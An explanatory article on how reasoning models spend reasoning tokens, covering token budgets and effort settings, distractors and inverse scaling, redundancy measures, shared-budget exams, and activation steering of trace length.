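# How reasoning models spend their reasoning tokens, and whether they can ignore irrelevant information as the budget grows

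## Reasoning tokens, budgets and distractors

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a chain of thought before it answers. This chain of thought is called the reasoning trace, and the tokens (words or pieces of words) that make it up are called reasoning tokens. The number of reasoning tokens is the usual measure of how much effort went into an answer. Users of OpenAI's programming interface cannot see these tokens, but according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, they still take up room in the context window (the limited amount of text a model can process at once), and OpenAI charges for them.

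Longer reasoning often improves answers. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on the data work of large companies, the mean score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rose from 33.3 at the lowest effort setting to 51.8 at the highest. Other models gained less evenly, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max scored slightly lower at high effort than at medium. When accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer, researchers call it inverse scaling in test-time compute. Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a prompt rather than to train the model. Irrelevant text in the prompt is one condition under which researchers have found inverse scaling.

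### A counting question with a distractor

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) give a simple counting question in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. The prompt begins "You have an apple and an orange", then includes a friend's riddle with a 61% probability that the two are exactly a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange. The final question is how many fruits there are, and the answer is 2.

The sentence about the 61% is a distractor, meaning text in the prompt that does not bear on the answer. Deleting the sentence, or changing 61 to 17, leaves the answer the same. Using the probability in the calculation also gives the same answer, because there are two fruits whether or not they belong to the named varieties, and 0.61 × 2 + 0.39 × 2 = 2. A hard negative is a distractor that closely resembles the question's subject but does not help answer it, such as, in this example, a sentence about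 how many pears the friend owns.

The two traces below are invented illustrations, not output from an experiment.

> *Illustration of a short trace:* There is one apple and one orange. That makes 2 fruits.

> *Illustration of a long trace:* There is one apple and one orange, so 2 fruits. But the riddle includes a probability of 61%, and I have not used it yet. Perhaps I need the expected number, 0.61 × 2 = 1.22. Wait, the variety does not change the count, so the answer is 2. Alternatively, the fruits may count only if they are exactly the varieties named. Then the expected number is 0.61 × 2 + 0.39 × 0 = 1.22. The answer is 1.22.

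The long trace reaches the right answer twice but moves away from it both times. Gema and colleagues saw a similar pattern in real traces, where the models considered the irrelevant details, then a simpler conclusion, then returned to the details and answered wrongly. On questions of this type, Claude Opus 4 became less accurate as it reasoned longer, while the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was more stable.

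### How a model writes a trace

A language model produces text one token at a time. Write *x* for the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂, … for the tokens that follow it. At step *t* the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary,

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

the software picks one of them, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, and appends it to the text. Then the same computation runs again on the longer text. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, describe this as the extension of a prefix, the prefix being everything written so far. The possible prefixes form a tree with the prompt at its root, and a finished response is one path from the root to a leaf.

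Everything to the right of the bar in the formula can affect the next token, including the whole prompt with the 61% in it. The network's attention mechanism gives weights to the earlier positions and combines the information held at each. Training can teach a model to put very little weight on an irrelevant sentence, but no separate step removes the sentence before the reasoning starts. The trace also becomes part of the prefix, so once the model has written "0.61 × 2 = 1.22", every later token depends on that line as well as on the riddle. Hariri and colleagues point out that because only one path is under way, a model that starts from a misconception can recover only by revising itself further along that path.

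The trace normally ends when the model generates a special end-of-reasoning token, after which it writes the answer. The model assigns that token a probability at each step, as it does any other token. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing, a simple way for software to control when the trace ends. To stop a trace, they append the end-of-reasoning token themselves. To prolong one, they suppress that token when the model produces it and add the word "Wait" instead. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaces the word with a dedicated token whose internal representation the researchers trained for the purpose. A trace can also run into a cap on the length of the whole response, and then there may be no answer to grade.

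The habit of writing long traces comes largely from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like the ones that scored well. An outcome reward is a score that depends only on whether the final answer is right. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to using nothing else when it trained R1-Zero, the model with which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins: it rewarded correct answers and, besides that, only the use of a fixed format that set the reasoning apart from the answer. For each question the model wrote 16 outputs, and output *i* with reward *rᵢ* received the advantage

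$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

A positive advantage makes the whole output more probable, including its detours. If longer attempts are right more often, the model learns to write longer ones, and this reward doesn't favour the shorter of two correct answers. R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, while its score on a mathematics competition for American school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also came to write "wait" far more often when it went back over its work. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a separate study of the finished R1 model, treats "wait" and "alternatively" as signs that the model is reconsidering earlier reasoning.

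### Budget, effort level and actual length

A token budget is either the maximum number of reasoning tokens a model may use or the number it is asked to use. AWS's *Extended thinking* describes a budget of the first kind, which users can set for Claude models on Amazon's cloud service. Gema and colleagues used the second kind in their experiments. Their prompt gave the model an approximate number of tokens and told it, in capitals, to use them all.

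A model may simply not comply with a request. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports a test of this on Qwen3-8B, a small model whose weights are public. Asked for 256 reasoning tokens, it wrote 433 on average; asked for 512, it wrote 667. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) expresses the miss as an adherence error,

$$\frac{\text{actual length} - \text{requested length}}{\text{requested length}},$$

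which comes to +0.69 in the first case and +0.30 in the second. Requests for more tokens failed too, because the traces settled at a length that depended on the problem. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) likewise found that an instruction in the prompt could not reliably hold a model to a limit. Its experimenters got firmer control by appending the end-of-reasoning token at a set point, which they moved in steps of 4,000 tokens from 0 to 28,000. This fixes the most that a model can write. It does not fix the least, since a model that finishes early never reaches the cut.

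An effort level is a coarser setting, such as low, medium or high, that lets a user ask for shorter or longer reasoning without specifying a number of tokens. Several recent Claude models accept only effort levels. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, for example, return an error when a request contains a numeric thinking budget, according to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*. Anthropic's guide to the setting, *Effort*, lists five levels and describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The setting affects the visible answer and tool use as well as the reasoning trace. A separate parameter sets a hard limit on the total tokens in the reasoning and answer. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a Claude model may skip the trace on simple requests when effort is set below the top levels.

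The same effort level can mean different things on different models. Anthropic warns that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking as on Claude Sonnet 5. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, two of the models in *Argo-Bench*, treat medium as high. Models also differ in how much effort changes the length of the trace. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that traces lengthen progressively as the effort value rises, on a scale where the public settings low, high and max stand for 50, 75 and 100. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B wrote much shorter traces when *BiasTrace* (2026) tested it on questions that probe for social bias. It averaged 86 reasoning tokens at medium effort and 24 at low. The median at low was 0, so at least half of the low-effort responses had no trace.

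The actual length is the number of reasoning tokens the model writes. Experimenters have to measure it, because setting a budget or an effort level doesn't fix it. Gema and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the budget they requested and the length they got, so they plotted accuracy against actual length. OpenAI's interface returned a token count, and for open-weight models they could count the tokens themselves. For the Claude models they had the text of the trace but no count, so they estimated one by running the text through another company's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) cautions that the token count is a coarse proxy for the reasoning that goes on, though it remains the standard one.

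### One long trace or several

Parallel sampling divides a token budget, say 16,000 tokens, among several separate traces for the same question and combines their answers, most simply by taking the most common one. The model generates each trace without access to the others, so neither errors nor useful intermediate results carry over between them.

Researchers disagree about whether it is better to spend tokens on one long trace or on several parallel ones. Muennighoff and colleagues expected one long trace to work better, because later steps can build on earlier ones. They found that majority votes over as many as 64 answers from an ordinary model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, did not match their own s1-32B. But s1-32B is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct after training on 1,000 reasoning traces, so the result reflects the training as well as how the tokens were spent. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025)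 keeps the reasoning model and the budget fixed. With 16,000 tokens, parallel traces gave around 22% more accuracy than one trace that the experimenters kept extending with a prompt to wait and think more. This comparison is cleaner, but it covers only mathematics problems and one way of extending a trace.

Parallel sampling only partly protects against a distractor, because every trace starts from the same prompt. Suppose each of five independent traces wrongly uses the 61% with probability 0.3, and all the traces that do so give the same wrong answer. A majority vote is then wrong about 16% of the time. If the probability is 0.6, the vote is wrong about 68% of the time, more often than a single trace.

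### Where the tokens go, and what irrelevant text does to them

Allocation is the division of reasoning tokens between questions, and between the parts of one trace. Overthinking is using more tokens on a question than is useful, as in the long trace about the apple and the orange. Underthinking is stopping, or switching to another approach, before the answer is well supported. Anyone who relies on a reasoning model therefore needs to know whether it uses its tokens where they help. The fruit example also raises the question of whether longer reasoning makes irrelevant text more harmful.

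Distractors can change how many reasoning tokens a model uses on a question. When Gema and colleagues added more distractors to their counting questions, the reasoning traces grew longer, although the counting was no harder. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports the same effect with hard negatives on several established benchmarks, where token use rose as accuracy fell. When a model uses many tokens on an easy question, distraction may therefore be the cause.

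Conversely, a larger budget can make a model more likely to take up a distractor. The short trace about the fruits ends before the 61% comes up. A model instructed to use 16,000 tokens has to fill them with something, and the riddle is the only unused material in the prompt. If a trace had a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking up the distractor at each token, independently of the rest, the chance of its doing so at least once would be about 10% over 100 tokens and 63% over 1,000. This is a toy calculation, because each token in a real trace depends on those before it. Taking up a distractor is also not yet an error, since a longer trace has more room to drop it again. In one example from Muennighoff and colleagues, s1-32B had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop when the added "Wait" led it to recount and find three. Gema and colleagues themselves cite earlier work in which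 more test-time compute made models more robust to adversarial attacks, which are inputs written to make a model fail.

Experimenters commonly test which effect prevails in one of two ways. In a controlled setup, they ask the model for different budgets and compare accuracy between them. In a natural setup, the model sets its own length, and experimenters draw several answers to each question, rank them from shortest to longest and compare accuracy by rank. A trace in the natural setup may be long because the model was already having difficulty, in which case the length did not cause the error. The controlled setup avoids this problem but depends on the model following the requested budget. Qwen3-8B, for example, used 433 tokens for a budget of 256.

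## Measuring where a model spends its tokens

The number of reasoning tokens alone does not show whether a model used them well, since two thousand may be far more than a sum needs but too few for a proof. Researchers therefore compare lengths between easy and hard questions, between right and wrong attempts at the same question, between questions that share a budget, and between parts of one trace. These comparisons are best made first on questions without distractors, because irrelevant text can itself change how much a model writes.

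### Length against difficulty

Testing whether a model writes more on harder questions requires a measure of difficulty that does not come from the model's own traces. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, used human response times. They gave people and reasoning models the same problems, timed the people to the millisecond, and counted the tokens in the models' traces. They counted tokens instead of timing the models because, as Michalowski explains in *The cost of thinking*, a model's running time depends more on the hardware than on the effort it puts into a problem. Of the seven types of problem, arithmetic took people the least time and the models the fewest tokens. The ARC challenge, in which the solver works out a transformation from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid, took the most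 time and tokens.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* reports that the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's token counts and human response times averaged 0.57 within a task and reached 0.97 between tasks. The between-task figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only seven task averages. Within a typical task, a correlation of 0.57 means that human response times account for about a third of the variation in trace length (0.57² ≈ 0.32). DeepSeek-R1 tends to write more on questions that take people longer, but there are many exceptions.

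In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) dispute what the correlation means. They varied the length of GPT-OSS-120B's traces on six of the tasks, including a condition with no trace, and accuracy barely changed on five. The model also used similar numbers of tokens to add single-digit and double-digit numbers, although people took longer on the double-digit sums. Vankov and colleagues suggest that the training data paired harder problems with longer demonstrations, so a model may produce longer traces for harder problems without needing them.

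The arithmetic comparison covered only 12 problems. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* uses 168 and compares easier and harder versions that differ in one of four ways: addition or subtraction, with or without carrying, two or three numbers, and one or two digits. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B wrote longer traces for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, although some of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. This is fairly good evidence that trace length follows difficulty even within arithmetic. It does not answer the objection about accuracy, because a model can write more on harder problems and still use more tokens than it needs to reach the same answers. A positive correlation between length and difficulty is therefore only a minimum requirement for good allocation.

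An experimenter can also vary difficulty by combining questions, which requires no human data. Adding two numbers and squaring the sum should take at least as many tokens as only squaring a number, because it includes that step. Zhang and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 instead wrote more when it only had to square a number. Their benchmark is small. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports that it has 40 initial tasks and that the researchers left out proprietary models because of the cost.

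Trace length may also stop rising when a problem becomes too hard for the model. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study from Apple, Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, which gets harder with more disks. The traces grew longer as the puzzles grew, then became shorter near the size at which accuracy fell to zero, even though the models were well below their token limits.

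Alex Lawsen replied that the collapse came partly from the design of the test. The models had to list every move, and a Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 32,767 for 15 disks. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. These objections weaken the claim that the models could not reason about large puzzles. The traces still got shorter, but perhaps for another reason, since a model that abandons a list of thousands of moves will write less even if it could have worked them out. Anyone who finds a similar fall should check that every question has a solution and that a full answer fits within the output limit.

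### Right and wrong attempts at the same question

Hard questions produce both longer traces and more errors, so if a model's wrong answers have longer traces than its right ones, question difficulty alone may explain the gap. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) tries to remove this effect by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same question. Wang reanalyses three tasks from the data that de Varda and colleagues released: ARC-style grid puzzles (H-ARC), physical and social inferences from short stories (INTUIT), and two-choice questions about relations (Cortes).

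The analysis fits the equation

$$\log t = \alpha + \beta c + \beta_{\text{model}}(c \times m) + \delta_{\text{agent}} + \gamma_{\text{item}} + \varepsilon,$$

where *t* is the length of an attempt in seconds or tokens, *c* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *m* is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The term γ absorbs whatever makes a question long for everyone, and δ absorbs the general pace of each model or of the human group. What remains is the difference between right and wrong attempts, which is β for people and β + β_model for models. Because the equation uses logarithms, it compares proportions, and the different units of seconds and tokens do not matter.

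On the grid puzzles, β_model was −0.66 (95% CI −0.81 to −0.50). When Wang analysed the two groups separately, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, while the models' successful traces were about 21% shorter than their failed ones. The differences on the stories went in the same directions, but the human difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.087). The results on the questions about relations were unclear. Separate analyses found that successful attempts were longer for both people and models, but a joint analysis reversed the result for models. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task, so a few questions could change the result.

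The grid-puzzle data contain one attempt per model per puzzle, so they only allow a comparison between different models on the same puzzle. They cannot show that a particular model would have written less if it had solved the puzzle. Right answers were also rare, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, failed 380 of 400 puzzles. To measure whether a single model writes less when it is right, an experimenter has to draw many answers to each question from that model, as in the natural setup.

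The content of the attempts gives some idea of where the extra effort went. People who worked longer on a grid puzzle also edited the grid more, and controlling for the number of edits cut the time gap between successful and failed attempts by about half. Some people failed quickly after a few edits and others failed after long work, so not all human failures came from giving up early. Among the models, failed traces on the grid puzzles contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of similar length. On the questions about relations, failed traces repeated more of their own wording. DeepSeek-V3, a model without a separate reasoning trace, also wrote longer outputs when it got those questions wrong, so long failures are not unique to reasoning models.

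### Questions that share one budget

When a model answers each question separately, wasting tokens on one question doesn't leave fewer for the others. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on exams in which all the questions share a single budget of reasoning tokens. Each exam puts 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions in one prompt and shows how many points each is worth. The model's goal is to score as many points as possible, and it may take the questions in any order, skip some and return to others. It writes one trace for the whole exam, and the software cuts the trace off when the budget runs out. A follow-up turn then collects the answers without using any of the budget.

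Fan and colleagues built 50 exams of each size and reused the same questions with different orders and point values. In some versions every question was worth 10 points, in others the values were random, and in others either the harder or the easier questions were worth more. They tested five open-weight models (two small ones trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and three from the Qwen3 family) and DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

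For every question they recorded the number of tokens it received, its position in the exam, its difficulty and its point value. They then calculated Spearman correlations, which compare rankings instead of raw numbers. A correlation of −1 between tokens and position would mean that every question received fewer tokens than the one before it. A plain correlation of this kind can mislead if the hard questions in an exam happen to come late or early. A partial correlation corrects for that. With *t* for tokens, *π* for position and *d* for difficulty, it is

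$$\rho_{t,\pi\mid d} = \frac{\rho_{t,\pi} - \rho_{t,d}\,\rho_{\pi,d}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{t,d}^2)(1-\rho_{\pi,d}^2)}}.$$

Suppose that in one exam the correlation of tokens with position is −0.30, that of tokens with difficulty is +0.30, and that of position with difficulty is +0.10. The partial correlation is then

$$\frac{-0.30 - (0.30 \times 0.10)}{\sqrt{(1-0.09)(1-0.01)}} = \frac{-0.33}{0.949} \approx -0.35.$$

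The harder questions in this exam came slightly later and took extra tokens, which masked part of the decline. Correcting for this makes the decline a little steeper.

The table gives averages over all seven models. The order of work is the order in which a model did most of its reasoning on each question.

| Rank correlation | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens with position, correcting for difficulty | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
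| Tokens with difficulty, correcting for position | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Tokens with point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Order of work with position, correcting for difficulty | +0.68 | +0.66 | +0.69 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and spent fewer tokens on later ones, especially in longer exams. They spent more tokens on harder questions in short exams, but this effect had largely disappeared in exams with 20 questions. Point values made almost no difference. The five open-weight models did substantial work on 80% of the questions in the shortest exams and 40% in the longest. DeepSeek-V4 Flash reached only 23% of the questions in the longest exams.

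With many questions and a tight budget, even a good strategy leaves some out, so lower coverage is not necessarily a fault. A model should be judged by whether it works on the questions that yield the most points per token. Fan and colleagues estimated this rate by giving each question to the same model alone, with up to 40,960 tokens, and dividing the point value by the tokens used. A 12-point question that took 3,000 tokens yields 4 points per thousand tokens, and a 6-point question that took 1,000 yields 6, so the 6-point question should come first. They assigned a rate of zero to questions that the model failed even with the large budget.

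In the 10-question exams with random point values and the easiest questions first, the set of questions the models worked on overlapped by 59% with the best-value set of the same size, the same as if they had chosen at random. The overlap with the earliest questions was 76%. The models spent 32% of their tokens on questions they had failed with the large budget. That probably overstates the waste a little, because it relies on one earlier attempt per question, and a model that failed once might succeed on another try.

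Answering questions in the order given can lower a model's score. When the easiest questions were worth the most, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro scored on average 16 to 19 points lower, on a 100-point scale, if the hardest questions came first than if the easiest did. Most of the open-weight models lost little or nothing from the same change. Telling the models to plan their token use raised the open-weight models' coverage of the longest exams from 40% to 54%, but it did not make them favour questions worth more points.

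A simple alternative to a shared budget is to divide the budget equally and ask each question in a separate prompt. The shared budget scored 2.6 points higher than the equal split with 5 questions, but with 20 questions it scored lower for every model, by 5 points on average. Part of that loss may come from questions interfering with one another, which separate prompts prevent, rather than from how the models allocated their tokens.

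The same pattern appeared when Fan and colleagues asked four of the models to predict the output of short computer programs. The correlation between a question's position and the tokens spent on it averaged −0.42, and the models worked through the questions almost exactly in the given order. In the exams with 20 questions, between 96% and 100% of the traces used the whole budget. The decline with position may therefore come partly from poor tracking of the budget. A model that takes the questions in order and misjudges how many tokens it has left will spend too few on the last ones, even if it would have divided the budget sensibly with a running count of its tokens. Qwen3-8B, one of the models in the mathematics exams, also missed its requested lengths on single questions.

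These results depend on a rule for assigning parts of the trace to questions. The prompt labels the questions Q1, Q2 and so on, and the text between two labels in the trace counts towards the question named by the earlier label. If a model finishes Q3 and begins Q4 without writing "Q4", its work on Q4 counts towards Q3, and Q4 may seem to have received no tokens. If it writes in the middle of Q7 that the problem resembles Q2, the text that follows counts towards Q2 until another label appears.

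Fan and colleagues treat a question as worked on only if it received at least 200 tokens or came up in at least two separate stretches of the trace, so that passing mentions don't count as attempts. This helps when a model begins by listing every question, but it can also exclude an easy question that the model solved in one stretch of 150 tokens. When they dropped the requirement, the correlation between order of work and position changed only from 0.69 to 0.70, so passing mentions have little effect on that result. This check does not detect work without a label. Finding it requires reading a sample of traces and comparing the rule's assignments with what the model was solving.

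### What follows the answer within one trace

The simplest measurement within a single trace is to find the first candidate answer and count what comes after it. In the invented long trace about the apple and the orange, the answer 2 appears in the first sentence and six more sentences follow. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan et al., 2026) gives a real example from DeepSeek-R1. The problem states that log *x*² is defined for *x* < *a* or *x* > *b* and asks for *a* + *b*. The first of the trace's 86 steps establishes that *x* can be anything except 0, so *a* and *b* are both 0 and the sum is 0. The other 85 steps derive this again in different ways, consider the logarithm's base, try another reading of the notation, and return to the same answer.

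However, the first number that looks like an answer may be only an intermediate result. Zhai and colleagues tested a rule that stops a trace when the last number mentioned is the same in two consecutive steps. On 450 DeepSeek-R1 traces for competition mathematics problems, the rule removed 68% of the words but lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 32.5%. The model often repeated an intermediate value before doing the final calculation.

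Their main measure avoids this problem by forcing the model to answer. They divide a correct trace into steps, starting a new step at each paragraph break and before words such as "So", "Wait" and "Alternatively", and merge very short pieces with the step before. Then they give the model its own first step, append the end-of-reasoning token and ask for the final answer. They repeat this with the first two steps, the first three, and so on. If *N* is the number of steps and *k*\* is the smallest number of opening steps after which the forced answer is right, the redundancy of the trace is

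$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k^*}{N}.$$

If a trace has 20 steps and its forced answer is first correct after step 4, its redundancy is 0.80. In the logarithm example, *k*\* is 1 and the redundancy is about 0.99. The model needed all 45 steps of a trace about converting numbers between bases, so that trace has a redundancy of 0.

Zhai and colleagues applied this measure to four reasoning models on two sets of problems, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). They had each model attempt 210 problems three times and kept the 1,880 traces that ended in a correct answer. They then repeated the measurement by giving the same opening steps to GPT-4o mini, which has no reasoning trace, and having it answer in place of the original model. The table gives the average redundancy.

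| Model | GSM8K, own answer | GSM8K, GPT-4o mini's answer | MATH-500, own answer | MATH-500, GPT-4o mini's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.8% | 58.1% | 69.0% | 58.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 91.0% | 60.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.5% | 34.1% | 61.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 90.6% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 31.0% |

When the models were made to answer partway through their own reasoning traces, between 61% and 93% of their steps were not needed to reach the answer. GPT-4o mini usually needed to see more of a trace before it got the answer right. The difference was largest for Qwen3-30B-Thinking's traces, so that model's figure of about 90% depends heavily on which model gives the answer. DeepSeek-R1's redundancy on MATH-500 changes much less, from 69% to 58%. The exact figure for DeepSeek-R1 is somewhat uncertain because a separate check on how to divide the traces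 gives about 76% for the same data.

A trace can have high redundancy even if its early steps don't contain the answer. In more than half of their correct traces, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-Thinking already answered correctly when forced to stop after the first step. On an easy problem, a model may answer correctly with hardly any written reasoning, whatever its first step contains. The definition of redundancy starts at one step, so it does not distinguish this case from a trace that solves the problem in its opening lines. Forcing an answer with no trace would show how many problems the model can solve without reasoning tokens.

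The measure also takes the earliest right answer even if it was a lucky guess. If a model answered correctly after step 3, wrongly after step 4, and correctly again only from step 15 onwards, its redundancy would still depend on step 3. A stricter version would use the first step from which every forced answer is right. Zhai and colleagues also know the right answer when they look for *k*\*, whereas the model does not know it while it is writing. Some of the steps that turned out to be unnecessary were checks that could have caught an error.

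A second test removes each step of a trace in turn and keeps the rest. Removing a step changed the answer in at most 8.9% of cases for any model and problem set. The remaining steps often repeat the result, which weakens this as evidence of waste. For QwQ-32B, the last 5% of a trace was enough to recover the answer every time.

Redundancy falls as problems become harder. Between the easiest and hardest of the five levels in MATH-500, it fell from 71.5% to 58.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 73.1% to 46.1% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The average number of steps DeepSeek-R1 needed before it could answer correctly when forced to rose from 1.6 to 19.0. A cut that is safe on easy problems would therefore remove necessary reasoning from many hard ones.

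Because the measure uses only correct traces, it also leaves out many of the longest ones, where DeepSeek-R1 was least accurate. It misses traces that reach the right answer and then change to a wrong one, as the long trace about the fruits did. To find such cases, an experimenter can force the model to answer after each step of every trace, correct or not, and record where the answer changes from right to wrong.

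## What determines how long a model reasons

Known influences on the length of a reasoning trace include the model's internal response to the question, the first token of the trace, the model's training and the user's effort setting. No single component of the model sets the length. The trace ends when the model produces an end-of-reasoning token. If that token had a probability of 1 in 1,000 at every step, traces would average 1,000 tokens, and halving the probability would double the average. In real traces the probability rises and falls with the text, but a small change that lasts for many steps can still alter the length a great deal.

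### An estimate before the first token

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether a model's activations predict the length of a trace before the model has written any of it. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. The researchers used questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, and recorded the activations at the token that opens the trace, when the model has processed the whole question.

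They then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a predicted number of reasoning tokens. For a question with activations *h* in a given layer, the prediction is $\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$. The fitting procedure chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b* to minimise

$$\sum_n (y_n - \hat{y}_n)^2 + \alpha \sum_j |w_j|,$$

where *yₙ* is the actual length for question *n*. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual questions. Sheng and colleagues fitted the probe on 90% of the questions and tested it on the rest. Predicted and actual lengths had a correlation of 0.84, so the prediction accounts for about 71% of the variation in length. Correlations exceeded 0.8 for models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and later layers gave better predictions than earlier ones.

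To find out how the activations carry this information, they used a method called difference in means. They averaged the activations for all questions at one level of difficulty and subtracted the average for the easiest level:

$$r_i = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{level } i) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{level } 1), \qquad i = 2, 3, 4, 5.$$

The four vectors *rᵢ* pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of about 0.99 (1 means identical directions). Their size grew with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra tokens the model used on harder questions.

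A direction can correlate with length without affecting it, so Sheng and colleagues also changed the activations directly, a technique known as steering. They averaged the four vectors into one vector *r* and added *λr* to *h*, with *λ* between −0.2 and 0.2. Negative values shortened the traces and positive values generally lengthened them, while the answer after the trace stayed about the same length. On three mathematics benchmarks, moderate positive steering raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model.

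The results were less regular on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The R1-Distill models in the table are smaller open models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs.

| Model | Tokens and accuracy, *λ* = −0.2 | No steering | *λ* = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022; 5.7% | 6,998; 33.9% | 8,380; 40.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886; 15.4% | 6,366; 50.8% | 5,137; 50.2% |
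| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 266; 17.4% | 5,881; 55.8% | 7,274; 54.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490; 48.4% | 8,088; 60.6% | 9,863; 55.9% |

The 14B model wrote less when Sheng and colleagues steered it in either direction, and QwQ-32B wrote more but became less accurate. GPQA questions have four options, so the scores well below 25% suggest that strong negative steering damaged the answers as well as shortening the reasoning. When the smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had to predict a program's output, cutting its traces from 4,682 tokens to 1,972 raised its accuracy from 8.7% to 26.3%. Sheng and colleagues explain that this model tended to lose track of the instructions in overlong responses, some of which hit the length cap.

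Steering works at least partly by changing the probability of the end-of-reasoning token. The model gives every candidate token a score called a logit, and a token with logit *z* gets a probability proportional to *e*ᶻ. Lowering an unlikely token's logit by 0.69 roughly halves its probability. Positive steering lowered the end-of-reasoning token's logit and negative steering raised it, and these changes were much larger than those for randomly chosen tokens.

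Changing that logit alone did not reproduce the effect. When Sheng and colleagues multiplied it by 0.8, all five models wrote far longer traces and almost never answered correctly. When they doubled it, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's trace shrank from 3,392 tokens to 1,013, but the text after the trace grew from 386 tokens to 5,795 and accuracy fell from 92% to 56%. Doubling it barely affected the three largest models. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the logit reflects a plan for the length but doesn't create it. The test is crude, because multiplication changes large logits more than small ones and moves negative logits in the opposite direction from positive ones.

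It is also uncertain whether the model has a plan for length at all. Harder MATH problems take longer, so a probe that picked up only difficulty would still predict length fairly well. The vectors may also reflect only difficulty, since they come from comparing levels of difficulty. Steering shows that the direction affects length, but Sheng and colleagues applied it at every position, including throughout the trace, so the result does not show that a value fixed before the first token determines the trace's length. A stricter test would steer only the prompt and check the probe on equally difficult questions that usually take different numbers of tokens.

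Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and models built on Qwen. A smaller check on a Llama-based model gave similar probe correlations, about 0.84 to 0.85.

Sheng and colleagues also ran a test that bears on irrelevant text. They altered 100 general questions with an attack designed to make reasoning models overthink. The probe predicted clearly longer traces for the altered prompts than for the originals, so the wording of a prompt can shift the activations associated with length before the model writes anything.

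### The first token of the trace

The same question can produce traces of very different lengths, because the software picks tokens partly at random. *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines the first token in traces from three R1-Distill models, two based on Qwen and one on Llama. On four sets of questions, at least 92% of traces began with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright" were longer on average. The difference remained when the experimenters forced the model to start with a particular token, so the first token itself affects the length.

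One possible reason is that "Okay" makes the early text wordier, which leads to more reasoning. To test this, the experimenters replaced only the first token of existing traces, kept the next 199 tokens, and let the model continue. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens that followed on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

| Model | "Okay" or "Alright" kept | Changed to "To" | Changed to "First" | "To" or "First" kept | Changed to "Okay" |
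|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based, 1.5B | 1,461 | 419 | 525 | 48 | 510 |
| Qwen-based, 7B | 1,019 | 483 | 347 | 43 | 75 |
| Llama-based, 8B | 1,348 | 683 | 666 | 47 | 235 |

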